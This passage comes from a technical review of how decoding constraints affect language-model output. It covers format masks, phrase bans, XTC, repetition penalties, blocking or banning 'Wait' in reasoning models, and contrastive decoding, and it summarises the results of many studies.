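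A cleaner control would be a draft that makes the format likely without solving the problem, such as a finished JSON answer to another question. The examples in the SQuAD prompts are similar, and they helped a great deal. But SQuAD mostly requires finding a phrase in a passage, so the forced opening may matter more there than in maths, where the written working may matter more.

Adding a "thinking" field to the format, before the answer, did not help on SQuAD either. In Schall and de Melo's tests, all eleven models got worse, and Phi-3 fell from 63.2 to 36.8 per cent. They suggest that reasoning and formatting together overtax the models. But they had limited SQuAD outputs to 64 tokens, and if that limit still applied, many models would have run out of space before reaching the answer.

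### Is it the prompt, the parser or the mask?

This dispute goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), by Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues. They compared ordinary answers with answers formatted in three ways: by a strict JSON mode, by instructions in the prompt, and by a model that converted a free answer afterwards. Strict formats tended to hurt reasoning. Converting afterwards gave nearly the same scores as ordinary text, apart from occasional conversion errors. On a medical diagnosis task with a fixed set of answers, JSON mode considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance, perhaps because it ruled out answers that weren't on the list.

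The company dottxt replied in 2024 that such comparisons were unfair because the constrained and unconstrained runs differed in more than the mask. The parser, the program that extracts the answer from the text, can also distort the result. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) compared ordinary answers with two methods that add a structured answer to the same reasoning, so any difference in score came only from how the answer was extracted.

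Later work by several of the same researchers shows how large that difference can be. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names. With Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, the ordinary answers scored 22.4 per cent when a fixed text pattern was used to extract them, and 62.9 per cent when a second model read them out of the reasoning. Masking the second model's output so that it had to give exactly four letters raised the score to 68.7 per cent.

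Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or beat free generation when they held the prompt and expected format constant. They also offer a proof that, for a fixed piece of reasoning, masking cannot make the correct output less likely if the rule allows that output, because masking divides its probability by feasible masses of at most one.

The proof is sound, but it counts an answer as correct only if it is in the required format. Suppose the correct answer is 14, and a model that nearly always replies in prose would write the exact JSON object containing 14 once in 10,000 attempts. If a mask raises that to one attempt in five, accuracy on this measure rises 2,000-fold, even if nine out of ten prose replies would have been correct. The proof also keeps the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover a mask that changes how the model reasons.

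Much of the benefit in their experiments came from rules about content. Enforcing the format alone helped little when the model already followed it. Requiring the answer to have exactly four or eight letters helped more consistently, by up to 17.4 per cent. Such a rule removes likely but wrong tokens as well as unlikely ones. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped too, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 6.6 per cent on problems from AIME 2026, a maths competition.

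Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran the broadest comparison. They gave six open models problems in maths, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Average accuracy was 61.5 per cent in free text, 57.3 when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7 when a mask also enforced it. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format that they tested statistically, 39 showed a significant effect, and 36 of those showed it even without the mask.

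Lee and colleagues trace the loss in accuracy to shorter answers. The formatted answer was shorter than the free one 71 per cent of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong least often where the length stayed about the same, and more than 40 per cent of the time where it changed most. The pattern was nearly identical with and without the mask. The formats included a field for reasoning, so giving a model room to reason does not ensure that it uses it.

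Asking for LaTeX also made prose worse. Five models lost between 5 and 16 points on a writing test scored by another model, and removing the markup before scoring made little difference. The experiment didn't block any tokens, so blocking can't have caused the decline.

Separating answering from formatting reversed most of the harm to reasoning. Having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass improved results in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened them in 2. Letting the model think before giving a formatted answer improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11.

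These results are hard to reconcile with those of Reddy and colleagues, who attribute most of the loss to the mask. The task explains part of the difference. In Lee and colleagues' tests of maths in JSON, asking for the format lowered scores by 6.6 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 4.3, compared with its overall average of 1.6. Scoring may also matter. Lee and colleagues found that an automatic checker exaggerated the loss by missing correct maths answers written in unfamiliar markup, so they used a language model to judge whether answers were equivalent. Reddy and colleagues also tested mostly smaller models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that keeping to a format can use up a substantial part of the capacity of a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and that the likely result is a wrong answer in valid JSON. But the mask lowered the score of Reddy and colleagues'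 14B model by 23 points, so model size does not fully explain the difference.

### When the rule rejects valid code

A JSON format usually permits every answer someone might want, but output constraints for programming languages often exclude some useful programs because a checker that works token by token can't support every feature of the language.

Biagiola and colleagues tested such a checker for TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that tracks the type of every value. Six models wrote short programs with and without the checker, and they solved more problems without it in almost every setting. Qwen2.5-32B, the best of the six, solved 82.3 per cent of one problem set without the checker and 72.3 per cent with it. Programs that ran out of time or tokens explain at most 3.5 percentage points of that gap.

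In one failure, the checker rejected a call to isPalindrome, a function that the model would have defined further down. The model had already written "is", so it completed the name as isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled and gave wrong results. In other runs, the same substitution made the model loop until it hit the limit.

This is the strongest support for the tail hypothesis among the format studies. At a low temperature, programs written under the checker were significantly less probable than those written without it on about 22 per cent of the problems, and no different on 76 per cent. Where both methods solved a problem, their programs were about equally probable. Programs that never finished were the least probable of all. This link between very low probability and failure matters because a mask that removes likely tokens is bound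 to produce some less likely text anyway.

Biagiola and colleagues then varied the rule itself, using TOML, a simple format for configuration files. The table gives the percentage of files that exactly matched the reference.

| Rule | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Full TOML grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
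| No optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| No space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The full grammar helped the smallest model most, because about 40 per cent of its unconstrained outputs had errors. Banning comments did no harm, but banning one optional space, which doesn't affect a file's meaning, cut the largest model's score from 62.5 to 1.9 per cent. The model failed to finish 97 per cent of the files.

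The damage therefore depends more on whether the model habitually uses what the ban removes than on the size of the ban. After writing a key such as "name", a model that always puts a space before the equals sign may give more letters a higher probability than an immediate "=". That would explain why it never finishes, although Biagiola and colleagues don't test this explanation.

If the damage comes from a poor fit between the model and the rule, training the model to follow the rule should reduce it. Biagiola and colleagues trained two models by rewarding them for writing programs that the TypeScript checker accepts. With the checker constraining its output, Qwen2.5-32B then rose from 72.3 to 77.6 per cent, still below the 82.0 per cent it scored without the constraint. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap between constrained and unconstrained scores almost closed, but mainly because unconstrained generation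 got worse.

*GrammarRL* rewards the model for what it writes under the mask rather than for obeying the rule. One part of the reward is the probability the original model assigns to the output without the mask. The other is how well the original model can reconstruct the input from the output, which penalises vague answers. The tasks were translating English into written labels for signs, sorting scientific abstracts by subject, and finding names in text. Scores were on average 9.8 points higher than those of a masked model that always picks the most likely allowed token.

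When the 1B model's reward used only the first part, probability, its score for sorting abstracts fell from 38.4 to 28.8. With both parts, it rose to 39.4. Some of the original errors also came from the search method rather than the model. Beam search raised the untrained 8B model's score for finding names from 75.2 to 85.7, more than training did. Every experiment used a mask, so the results don't show how much of the initial error the mask caused.

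### Models built for structured output

Many developers now use a model's built-in structured output feature. Lee and colleagues tested this feature on four commercial models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a model had to answer in JSON instead of free text, with extended thinking switched off.

| Model | Science | Maths | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −1.5 | +0.7 | −9.2 |
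| GPT-5.4-nano | −2.0 | +2.2 | +4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.5 | +4.7 | +7.6 |

The three newer models lost almost no accuracy when a format was required, and often gained some. Lee and colleagues checked samples of the logic puzzles that GPT-5.4-nano and Grok got right only in a structured format. The free-form answers had mostly failed because of real reasoning errors, so the format seems to have made the models work more methodically. The companies don't publish enough about their training to show whether practice with JSON explains the newer models' results.

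All four are small or fast models, much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the results are only indirect evidence about the strongest ones. Stronger models usually reason before they answer, and in the open models, reasoning first removed most of the loss on reasoning tasks.

Models may be resistant to the loss only in formats they have practised. A mask that enforced XML lowered GPT-5.4-nano's maths score by 59 points, while asking for XML without the mask lowered it by less than 3 points. Under the mask, the model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a remark that it would proceed to solve the problem, and never did the calculation. With the same prompt and mask, it scored 29.5 per cent and the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7 per cent.

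## What happens when words, phrases or top choices are banned?

Format rules mostly control an answer's layout. Other vetoes target particular words, overused phrases or whichever token is currently most likely. Paech and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they enforced the same bans on one model in four ways.

### Four ways to ban the same clichés

Paech and colleagues had Gemma-3-12B write 2,000 pieces from Reddit writing prompts, then listed the words and phrases it used far more often than human writers do. For example, it used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often. They banned 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 of these patterns and collected 1,000 new outputs for each condition, which GPT-5 scored for quality. Without a ban, the model scored 67.8 out of 100.

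The crudest method masked the first token of every listed pattern. With 8,000 patterns, quality fell to 28, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The backtracking sampler returns to the start of a banned phrase only after the whole phrase has appeared. It removed every banned pattern, and quality rose slightly above the baseline, but generation was 69 per cent slower with 1,000 patterns and 96 per cent slower with 8,000.

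Both methods used the same list, but the first-token mask forbade far more text, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "catatonic". With thousands of entries, it blocked the beginnings of many ordinary words, so the collapse to 28 doesn't show what happens when a model loses only its favourite phrases. The sampler's result is better evidence of that, and suggests that the model had good substitutes for nearly all of them, at least according to an AI judge. The sampler also used min-p to filter out unlikely candidates whenever it drew again, which may explain part of its advantage.

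The other two methods trained the veto into the model, so generation stayed fast. Both learned from the sampler's records, which paired each rejected token with plausible replacements. DPO raised one replacement relative to the rejected token in each example. Final token preference optimisation (FTPO), which Paech and colleagues designed for this purpose, raised several at once and limited how far the model could change. For each replacement it calculates

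Δ = replacement's logit − rejected token's logit,

and stops pushing the two apart once Δ reaches a set margin. It also penalises changes to the logits of all other tokens, in proportion to the square of the change. The replacements and the rejected token can move more freely.

| Method | Patterns banned | Writing quality | Banned patterns removed | Variety of vocabulary (baseline = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
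| None | 0 | 67.8 | 0% | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 68.9 | 92% | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 67.3 | 90% | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 67.5 | 83% | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 63.0 | 82% | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 58.2 | 81% | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 54.6 | 81% | 74 |

DPO lowered quality by 4.8 to 13.2 points according to the paper's table, though the paper's text says 6 to 15. FTPO kept quality within about a point of the baseline and removed more of the clichés than DPO at every list size.

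FTPO needed limits on its changes to preserve quality. When Paech and colleagues in effect switched off the margin, the method removed 98 per cent of the banned patterns, but quality fell to 19.6 and the output degenerated into single repeated words. The rejected tokens' logits had dropped by 7.0 on average, compared with 3.9 under the normal settings. DPO could also preserve quality if a stricter setting kept the model closer to the original, but it then removed only 75 per cent of the patterns on a list of 1,000. Whether banning the same list of phrases damages a model's prose therefore depends on how training enforces the ban.

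### Removing the most likely tokens

Exclude Top Choices (XTC) doesn't need a list, because it removes tokens for being likely. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *XTC*, describe the procedure at each step:

1. Find every token whose probability is at least a fixed floor, such as 0.1.
2. If fewer than two tokens clear the floor, change nothing.
3. Otherwise, decide at random whether to act. At full strength the sampler always acts, and at half strength it acts half the time.
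4. When acting, remove all the tokens that cleared the floor except the least likely of them. If this would remove a protected token, such as a line break, change nothing.
5. Renormalise.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.12, and the tail has 0.08 in total. All three are above a threshold of 0.1, so XTC removes the first two. Renormalising the remaining 0.20 raises the third token to 0.60 and the tail from 0.08 to 0.40, even though XTC is designed to keep a plausible alternative.

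Adding min-p largely solves this problem. With min-p at 0.1 before XTC, the floor is a tenth of 0.50, which removes tail tokens below 0.05 and leaves the third token as the only choice. Applying min-p after XTC is less strict, because the floor is then a tenth of 0.60, equivalent to an original probability of 0.012, so a tail token that started at 0.02 would survive. In Weidmann and colleagues' tests, adding min-p lowered the rate of repeated three-word sequences from 4.8 to 3.5 per cent and raised the average score from two AI judges.

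XTC does nothing when one token has nearly all the probability. At the peaked step in the earlier table, only the top token meets XTC's probability threshold, so XTC keeps it. For the same reason, XTC would not remove "Obama" after "Barack".

Weidmann and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 100 creative-writing prompts with and without XTC at full strength, and three people compared each pair blind. They preferred the XTC text for creativity in 62.3 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary text in 21.0 per cent. They rated the XTC text's quality as equal or better in 84.4 per cent. Two AI judges found no significant change in overall quality, but they rated only 24 pairs, and their results are consistent with a loss of up to 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

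XTC also harmed instruction following less than a higher temperature did. At half strength, it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's IFEval score by 1.7 points, from 81.2 per cent to 79.5. Raising the temperature to 1.15 increased the variety of wording by a similar amount but lowered the score by 8.8 points. Unlike XTC, a higher temperature acts at every step, including those where an instruction leaves only one correct token.

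These results come from different settings, so they don't show that XTC at full strength both improves creativity and loses only 1.7 points. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the IFEval scores. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who invented XTC, co-wrote the evaluation. Three of his coauthors also worked on the study of banned clichés, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

XTC is also unsuitable for tasks that require exact output. Weidmann and colleagues found that code failed its tests significantly more often when XTC acted on more than 15 per cent of eligible steps, and they set the limit for extracting structured data at 20 per cent. XTC can also remove correct facts. If a model is asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* and gives "Charles" a probability of 0.80 and "Alfred" 0.15, XTC at full strength removes "Charles" every time.

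### When a word has to appear again

Repetition penalties can break the loops that Holtzman and colleagues found, but they also penalise words that a text needs to repeat.

If a biography has used "Elizabeth" ten times, a frequency penalty of 0.5 lowers the name's logit by 5, which divides its odds by about 148. A probability of 0.99 would fall to 0.40, assuming the other candidates haven't appeared before. A presence penalty of 0.5 would lower it only to 0.98, however often the name had appeared. In a biography, "she" or "the queen" may do just as well, but if the repeated word is a drug name in a patient's notes, the alternative may be a different drug.

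N-gram blocking is stricter. It forbids any token that would complete a sequence of n tokens already in the text. Suppose n is 3 and a telephone number consists of the tokens "555", "014" and "927". The model can write the number once, but if it starts to repeat it, the block forbids "927" after "555" and "014", so the model has to end the number differently. The result may look normal but belong to a stranger. Going back to the start of the number would not help, because no other digits are correct.

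Don't Repeat Yourself (DRY), another sampler that Paech and colleagues describe, stops a model from repeating sequences that have already appeared several times. This only delays the problem, because a long contract can repeat a company's name dozens of times. Weidmann and colleagues found that combining mild repetition penalties with XTC made text more varied. Their measures of variety can't detect this kind of damage, since changing a name halfway through a story would raise the score.

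The cases so far suggest that the harm a ban does depends on whether a good alternative exists at the position where it applies. A story can use "Nadia" instead of "Elara", but a different telephone number would be wrong. The banned token's probability isn't enough to predict the harm, because a model can assign very high probability to a cliché as well as to a fact.

The soft version of the backtracking sampler partly follows this rule. Paech and colleagues suppose, in the example of the essay on tapestries, that the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural", the next most likely word, 0.0005. The sampler multiplies the probability of "Tapestry" by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban. A strength of 0.2 lowers it to 0.0099. "Mural" has only about a twentieth of that probability, so min-p at 0.1 excludes it and the sampler keeps "Tapestry" despite the ban. At a strength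 of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90 per cent of the banned phrases from ordinary writing but still allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

The soft ban works only as far as probability indicates which alternatives are good. If "Charles" were on the list and "Alfred" had a probability of 0.15, it would switch to the wrong name.

### Blocking the end of a model's reasoning

Experiments on reasoning models test the rule more directly, because researchers have blocked a single important token and varied what replaces it. These models write a special token when they finish their working and are about to answer. In *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the decoder blocks that token so that the model has to continue, and usually adds "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" is added, it rereads the word and finds the third.

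The table gives the percentage of questions that the paper's model, s1-32B, answered correctly. AIME 2024 has 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| End of reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blocked | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Blocked twice, nothing added | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Blocked twice, "Alternatively" added | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
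| Blocked twice, "Hmm" added | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Blocked twice, "Wait" added | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

When the model was banned from stopping and nothing was added, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on GPQA. The decoder always took the most likely allowed token, so random draws from the tail can't explain the loss. Adding "Wait" or "Hmm" under the same ban removed the loss entirely. This fits the rule, since both words give the model a natural way to continue after it has apparently finished. They may also help by prompting it to check its work. The differences are small, since 2.5 points on GPQA is five questions and the gain on AIME is one problem.

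Muennighoff and colleagues raised the AIME score to 57 per cent by blocking the token, but the improvement levelled off when they blocked it six times, and blocking it too often led to loops.

Later tests found less benefit. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple: An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined five models on AIME 2024, including s1-32B, whose score fluctuated after more than four added "Waits". In repeated runs with the other four models, the first "Wait" left the answer unchanged 70 to 99 per cent of the time, and two "Waits" raised accuracy by 0 to 3.3 points. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model corrected its answer after the first "Wait" but changed it back after the second. Wu prompted these four models again after they had finished instead of masking a token, so the results test the effect of the added word more than that of the ban.

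Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did block the token and add "Wait", using three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one GSM8K test, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at 15,980 tokens. Some of the shorter runs had a length cap, so lifting it may account for part of the rise, but the later fall is harder to dismiss. They also found that answers became much more varied as the reasoning grew longer. Using the same number of tokens for several independent attempts and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by up to 22 per cent.

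The same continuation can therefore be a good alternative after the first block but a poor one after the tenth. After one block, there may still be an error for the model to find. Once it has checked a correct answer several times, further checking mostly gives it more chances to switch to a wrong one.

### Banning "Wait"

The opposite veto stops a model from reconsidering. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called NoWait, which almost completely blocks every token containing any of 17 words that often accompany second thoughts, such as "wait", "hmm", "but", "however" and "check". Because the list includes "oh", the researchers had to exempt "Ohio" by hand.

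The three text models in the main tests lost little accuracy and wrote 13 to 31 per cent less. QwQ-32B's accuracy went from 91.3 to 95.5 per cent on AMC 2023, an easier maths competition, from 73.3 to 71.3 on AIME 2024, and from 66.7 to 68.0 on AIME 2025. Each AIME has 30 problems and was run five times, so a change of two points is only three answers out of 150. Accuracy fell more on image tasks. On one set of visual reasoning problems, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking dropped from 34.8 to 27.5 per cent.

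The models could still check their work without these words. Wang and colleagues compared two Qwen3-32B solutions to the same problem. The one written under the ban still rejected a false root and tested the final numbers in both equations, while the ordinary one worked through essentially the same algebra five times.

The ban may do so little harm because reflection rarely changes a model's answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems and found that their reflections mostly confirmed an answer they had already reached. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), a penalty on similar words shortened responses on MATH500 by about 1,000 tokens each and barely changed accuracy. In one example from the paper, inserting a single "wait" made the word about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. Blocking the first "wait" could therefore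 improve the prefix by preventing a series of unnecessary checks.

But the ban caused smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, to lose more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning. They think that such models depend on the wording they copied, whereas Qwen3-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The smaller models were also less capable to begin with, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

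Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, reached the opposite conclusion from NoWait. They found that the points where a model's internal state was most informative about the correct answer often coincided with words such as "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". Blocking those words significantly harmed reasoning, while blocking the same number of random tokens made little difference. But the list includes words used to introduce a conclusion as well as words used to question one, and a model that can't write "So" or "Therefore" may find it harder to take the next step. The random tokens are also a weak comparison unless the model would have used them about as often, because banning a word the model wouldn't have used has no effect.

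Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) used a better control in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They banned reflective words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "alternatively", and separately banned ordinary words that occurred about as often, such as "first", "number" and "total". The table shows the percentage of questions that two distilled models answered correctly. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

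| Model and test | No ban | Reflective words banned | Equally common words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.4 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.5 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.4 |
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 28.5 | 27.5 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.6 | 74.4 |

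Banning ordinary words gave lower scores than banning reflective ones in all eight comparisons, although some differences were tiny. The rule predicts this if a solution can do without "hmm" more easily than without "total". The 7B model also did better under the reflective ban than the 1.5B model. Its scores rose on three tests, while the smaller model's rose on two and its AIME score fell by a third. Yu and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to express the same thought. In one response produced under the reflective ban, the model still wrote that there must be a mistake and reread the problem. A small model may therefore fail to find a good alternative even when the language has one.

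Some of the gains may have come from the limit on response length. Yu and colleagues capped each response at 4,096 tokens, while the three text models in the main NoWait tests averaged over 12,000 on AIME. If the ban shortened the reasoning, more responses would have reached an answer before the limit, and accuracy could have risen even if the reasoning was no better. Unlike NoWait's mask, theirs blocked only the last token of a word made of several, so a model could write most of "Alternatively" but not finish it. These broken words may have caused some of the harm to the smaller model, which could be tested with a sampler that goes back to the start of the word.

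## How can contrastive decoding overrule the likeliest token and still read well?

A list of banned words applies the same rule to a word wherever it appears. Contrastive decoding judges each token in context, by comparing the probabilities that a strong model and a weak model give it. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the method for open-ended text. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic even more than large ones do, so a token that the weak model favours more than the strong one may well be one of these faults. The score for each token is

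log p(strong) − log p(weak),

where each p is the probability that the model in question gives the token. A second rule restricts the choice to plausible tokens, whose probability under the strong model is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Li and colleagues set the fraction at 0.1. This floor is the same cut-off that min-p sampling uses.

### Why the score needs a floor

Suppose three of the candidates at one step have these probabilities:

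| Token | Strong model | Weak model | Score | Above the floor of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.18 | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.10 | Yes |
| C | 0.000001 | 0.0000000001 | 9.21 | No |

Without the floor, C wins by a wide margin, even though the strong model gives it a one-in-a-million chance. The floor rules out C, so B wins.

C's high score is hardly any evidence that C fits the sentence. Both models give C almost no probability, and training does little to make the ratio between two such tiny probabilities accurate. The score depends only on that ratio, so a negligible difference in probability can produce the highest score. In a real example from Li and colleagues, the best continuation was "1961", but "NetMessage" scored highest, with a probability of 3 in a billion under the strong model and 8 in 100 trillion under the weak one.

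The floor also protects tokens that are obviously right. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero and many bad tokens would beat it without the floor. With the floor at 0.1, no other token qualifies once the top one has a probability above about 0.91, because all the others together have less than a tenth of that. Contrastive decoding can therefore overrule the top token only when another token has at least a tenth of its probability. Exclude Top Choices also keeps the top token when no other token is likely enough.

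Many later methods use the gentler formula given earlier, which adds the contrast to the strong model's own score. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show that it amounts to multiplying each token's strong-model probability by

(p(strong) / p(weak))^β

and then renormalising, where β is the strength of the contrast. At a β of 0.5, B would beat C even without a floor, but above about 1.6, C would win. This fits their finding that the exact height of the floor matters little while β is below 1. A decoder that draws at random is more exposed, since thousands of tokens like C could each gain some probability.

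### What happened without it

Li and colleagues gave models the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, and had them write another 256 tokens. One pair of models was OPT-13B and OPT-125M, which has about a hundredth as many parameters. On Wikipedia, always choosing OPT-13B's most likely token produced almost nothing but repetition and scored 0.03 out of 1 for diversity, while contrastive decoding scored 0.91. On MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text, also from 0 to 1, contrastive decoding also scored 0.91, compared with 0.89 for top-p sampling and 0.08 for always choosing the most likely token.

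Across all the comparisons, human raters preferred contrastive decoding to top-p 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. They favored top-p only for the fluency of GPT-2 XL's stories. Some of the gains came from beam search, which the method also used. When Li and colleagues sampled from the contrastive scores instead, GPT-2 XL's MAUVE score fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

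Removing the floor reduced quality far more. With GPT-2 XL, MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.01 and perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000. The score for similarity in meaning between the prompt and the continuation fell from 0.69 to 0.23. The text was so random that it never repeated itself, which gave it a perfect diversity score.

Both runs used the same models and score and differed only in whether tail tokens could be chosen, so they are strong evidence that the tail can ruin text. They are also an extreme case, because a mask keeps the model's own ranking of the remaining tokens, whereas the difference of logs favors the tail tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two models.

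### Better reasoning, worse recall

O'Brien and Lewis tested whether contrastive decoding also helps with problems that have a right answer. They paired LLaMA models of various sizes with a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model and had them solve GSM8K problems step by step. The 65-billion-parameter model solved 51.0 per cent of the problems when it always took the most likely token, 57.7 per cent with a β of 0.25, and 56.8 per cent with a β of 0.5.

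The floor can't explain this gain. The likeliest token always clears the floor, so the floor alone changes nothing when the decoder always picks that token. It can matter when the decoder samples at random, so O'Brien and Lewis tested that case too. The floor alone improved single random attempts but not majority votes over many attempts. The full method raised the result of a majority vote over 20 attempts from 68.0 to 74.0 per cent.

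Accuracy on other tasks fell, from 72.2 to 69.9 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 60.0 to 57.8 on the science questions of OpenBookQA, and from 58.4 to 57.6 on bare arithmetic. The smaller LLaMA models lost between 1.9 and 3.6 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

Too much contrast could also undo the gain on GSM8K. At a β of 1, the 65-billion-parameter model scored 44.6 per cent, well below its score without contrast, even though every token still had to meet the probability floor.

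The example of *The Origin of Species* suggests how this can happen. Suppose the strong model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.60 and "Alfred" 0.15, while the weak model gives them 0.70 and 0.03. Both names are above the floor. "Charles" scores higher at a β of 0.5, but "Alfred" scores higher at a β of 1. The weak model has learned the famous answer too, so the contrast lowers that answer's score relative to "Alfred". O'Brien and Lewis didn't test this explanation, but they found that a weak model with 7 billion parameters, which would share more of the strong model's knowledge, made GSM8K results worse.

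### Contrasting a model with itself

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses no second model and instead compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. The paper gives the example of the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia", the right answer, becomes more probable in later layers. Subtracting an early layer's predictions therefore favours "Olympia". *DoLa* keeps the floor at 0.1 because very small probabilities vary erratically between layers.

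On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points for the first LLaMA models. Ordinary contrastive decoding made answers more truthful partly by making the model decline to answer more often. With it, the 33-billion-parameter model replied "I have no comment" 63 per cent of the time, up from 38 per cent.

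DoLa's results have not carried over well to later models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested it on ten models and found substantial gains on TruthfulQA only for LLaMA 1 and Pythia. Even with the best settings they tried, Qwen 2 72B's accuracy fell from 44 to 39 per cent. Part of the original gain came from the scoring. On one measure, the smallest LLaMA model had appeared to improve from 41 to 64 per cent, but when they converted the contrastive scores into proper probabilities, it reached only 52. They also found that right and wrong answers start to become likely at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier layer does little to separate them.

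*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) found no benefit for Llama-3-8B-Instruct either. All seven versions of DoLa scored between 58 and 60 per cent on TruthfulQA, against about 61 without it, although differences this small are within the noise. Raising the strength of ordinary contrastive decoding from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the share of true answers from 84 to 93 per cent but cut the share of informative ones from 76 to 42. Asking the model to reason before it answered raised its overall score from 61 to 73 per cent.

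*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results, with improvements at least as large as DoLa's on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers the true continuation of a passage. It leaves free-form text to future work, so it doesn't address the problem of empty answers.

Context-aware decoding compares the same model's predictions with and without a source document, and favours words that the document makes more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *Trusting Your Evidence* that this improved the factual accuracy of LLaMA's summaries by 14.3 per cent. It worked especially well when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training. For facts stated in a document, this comparison is more relevant than one with a weaker model, which may have learned the same facts.

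### Do the visual gains come from the contrast?

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there, perhaps because such objects often appear in similar scenes. Several methods try to prevent this by contrasting the model's normal predictions with predictions it makes under worse conditions. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image.

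Much of the early evidence came from POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that contrastive decoding methods score well on it for two reasons unrelated to better image recognition.

One is a shift towards "yes". Half of the correct answers on POPE are "yes", but on one set of images LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" only 39.2 per cent of the time. VCD raised that share to 46.4 per cent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. On another set, where the model already said "yes" too often, VCD raised the share from 54.0 to 63.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent. A crude rule that answered "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close was more accurate than VCD on the first set, at 89.6 per cent.

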